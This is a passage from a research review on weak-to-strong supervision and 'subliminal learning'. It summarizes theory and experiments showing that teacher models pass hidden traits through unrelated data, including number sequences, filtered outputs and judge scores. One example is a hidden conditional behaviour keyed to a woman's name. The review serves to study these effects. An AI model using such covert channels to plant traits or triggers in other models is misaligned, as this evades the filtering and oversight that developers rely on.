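The result assumes that both models can represent the task almost perfectly, so that noise causes most of the error. For the part of the task that the supervisor can't represent, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the student could still inherit the whole error. In simulations with little noise, students sometimes failed to beat their supervisors.

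Even if the student beats its supervisor, an operator who has the supervisor's n labels might do better by training the strong model on them directly. In simulations where noise dominated, weak supervision beat direct training when the overlap was 10 and there were enough weak labels, but it lost when the overlap was 90.

Dong and colleagues also estimated people's ages from photographs, with one student and five supervisors. They report that students recovered more of the performance gap when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimensions. But to compare models of different widths, they first applied a random rotation, which destroys any correspondence between the two sets of coordinates. On average, the resulting estimate is d_s × d_w divided by the larger width, whatever the models represent, so the experiment provides little evidence about overlap. They also found that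 adding noise to the training labels raised the share of the gap recovered, as the theory predicts, and this result doesn't depend on the overlap estimate.

### Two differences with opposite effects

Xue and colleagues' shortfall theorem covers useful features that the supervisor lacks and so does not teach the student to use, even though the student has them. Dong and colleagues' result is that the student filters out errors from features that only the supervisor has. Both effects appear in a small example.

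Let a, b and c be uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let the correct answer be 3a + 2b. The student represents a and b and has plenty of weak labels. Each supervisor learned from a few noisy labels, so its weights are inaccurate. Every supervisor's weight on a is 4 instead of 3. Supervisors that represent b give it a weight of 3 instead of 2, and those that represent c give it a weight of 2 instead of 0.

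| Supervisor's features | Supervisor's prediction | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain over supervisor | CKA with student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4a | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| a, c | 4a + 2c | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| a, b | 4a + 3b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 4a + 3b + 2c | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.82 |

The ceiling's error is 0, so the student's shortfall equals its error. The shortfall depends only on whether the supervisor represents b, and the student's gain over the supervisor depends only on whether the supervisor represents c. The supervisor most like the student, with features a and b, produces one of the two best students but no gain. Likeness therefore seems harmful when measured by gain but helpful when measured by the final student's error.

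The baseline for measuring improvement also matters. If the untrained student predicts 0 for everything, its error is 13, and training reduces it by 8 or by 11. Unlike the gain over the supervisor, this improvement is larger when the shortfall is smaller. Goel and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained student, while Charikar and colleagues' misfit result concerns the gain over the supervisor.

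CKA ranks the supervisors sensibly here only because the features have equal variance. If c has variance 9 and the supervisor's predictions stay the same, CKA for the supervisor with all three features falls to 0.16, far below the 0.71 for the supervisor with only a, even though the latter's student is worse. A useful score would have to treat the two kinds of difference separately, which a symmetric measure cannot do.

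### A preference hidden in numbers

A supervisor's labels can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
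2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. A student trains on these requests and answers.
4. Researchers ask the student about the trait.

They also filter the answers to remove any mention of the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a replication, used Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student named the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

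The effect goes beyond simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name.

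In all these experiments, the teacher and the student came from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the teacher's preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' work didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit for a judge that only scores the student's own outputs. The judge's hidden preference passed to the student through the scores, but no transfer was detected when the judge and the student had different base models.

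### Why one gradient step is enough

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a single training step. Suppose the teacher starts from weights θ₀ and takes one small gradient step v, which strengthens the trait. Let J be the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the model's outputs on the unrelated data. The step changes the teacher's outputs on that data by about Jv.

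The student also starts from θ₀ and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step points along Jᵀ(Jv). Its dot product with the teacher's step is

v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's step. Because v was the direction that strengthened the trait fastest, the student's step can't weaken the trait, as long as the steps are small enough for this approximation. The data can be about any subject, provided that the teacher's step changes the teacher's outputs on that data.

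The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, or very nearly, and that each takes one small step. It guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, and it doesn't guarantee even the direction when the starting weights differ. For example, a model might have two weights, where θ₁ is the strength of the trait and θ₁ + θ₂ is the output on unrelated data. The teacher raises θ₁, so its output rises. A student with the same structure imitates this by raising both weights, so its trait grows. A student whose output is instead θ₂ − θ₁ matches the higher output by raising θ₂ and lowering θ₁, so its trait weakens. If all weights start at 0, the two students have identical outputs before training.

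Li and colleagues tested how starting weights affect transfer in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added meaningless extra outputs to the network and trained the teacher only on the digits. The student then learned to imitate the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student classified 75.16% of digits correctly when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.52%, about chance, when it didn't.

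Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the helpful alignment persisted over many training steps in a similar network. It was positive on 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the student's gradient and the gradient for the digit task. An alignment this small can still add up to a large effect. When they removed the aligned part of each step, average digit accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before.

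### Transfer between different models

The theorem's condition is sufficient for transfer but not necessary, and later experiments found transfer without it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A Llama-3.1-8B student went from never naming the cat in 1,000 answers to naming it in a few percent, while a Qwen student named it in 57% to 80%.

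In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models, mostly Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. The table gives the share of runs in which a student favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in that animal's probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median rise (percentage points) |
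|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
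| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" are the random weights before pre-training. The theorem requires the teacher and student to share weights when fine-tuning begins, so only the same-model rows meet its condition. Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of training data lost most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are required because they give both networks the same link between a preference and particular numbers. The Pythia results suggest that shared initial weights help, but transfer occurred without them, and for OLMo they helped no more than shared training text did.

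Some of the cross-model effects in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to model language, so they may overstate what would happen in practice. However, most tests check only for the teacher's own trait, so they would miss effects on other traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student more than it strengthens the same one.

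When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, transfer between different models was more consistent, appearing in 26 of 30 pairs. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is the direction that matters for weak supervision, but acquired little from any of them. However, the full probabilities include those for animal names. In a version that used only the most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M after Tang and colleagues removed the animal names.

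### Shared weights are a stronger condition than similar geometry

Two copies of one base model have identical activations on every input, and they respond identically to the same training. A high similarity score means only that two models arrange some set of inputs in much the same way. It doesn't determine how a change in either model's weights would affect its outputs, which is what the theorem depends on. (The weights needn't be the same numbers. An exactly rotated copy of a model would respond to plain gradient descent just as the original does. But separately trained models aren't exact rotations of each other.)

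Alpman and Altun's probes for harmful requests kept about 99% of their native performance across model families, including pairs with Llama 3.1 8B. But a preference hidden in number sequences hardly passed from Qwen to that same Llama model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts largely like adding a steering direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the numbers the teacher generates. Two models may both have a direction for loving cats, but adding it to each can change their choice of numbers in unrelated ways.

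One experiment used directions for ten traits, extracted from Qwen2.5-7B and from OLMo-3-7B. Adding a model's own direction for a trait made it better at predicting the numbers it had generated under the instruction for that trait. But adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as expected if the side effects that carry the hidden signal differ between models. It also made no difference to how well OLMo predicted ordinary text that Qwen had written under the same instructions, although it should have helped if the directions had the same meaning in both models. The two models' directions may therefore differ in meaning as well as in side effects.

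No published study seems to have tested whether representational similarity between two models predicts how much of a trait passes between them. Researchers have tested predictors based on the trait or the individual model. Blank and colleagues found that animals whose directions steered Qwen well also tended to be the ones whose preferences passed on (a rank correlation of 0.752 over 16 animals). Tang and colleagues found a similar link in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after accounting for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, a quantity that is easier to measure.

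Tang and colleagues also moved preferences between checkpoints from the same pre-training run. They modeled the amount of transfer as a number for the teacher times a number for the student, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were. In thirteen sets of Pythia checkpoints, this formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out cases. Closeness mattered, but the separate teacher and student numbers accounted for most of the variation. Some checkpoints were much better teachers than students, which a symmetric similarity score can't capture. Checkpoints from one run are unusually alike, though, so similarity might matter more among models from different developers.
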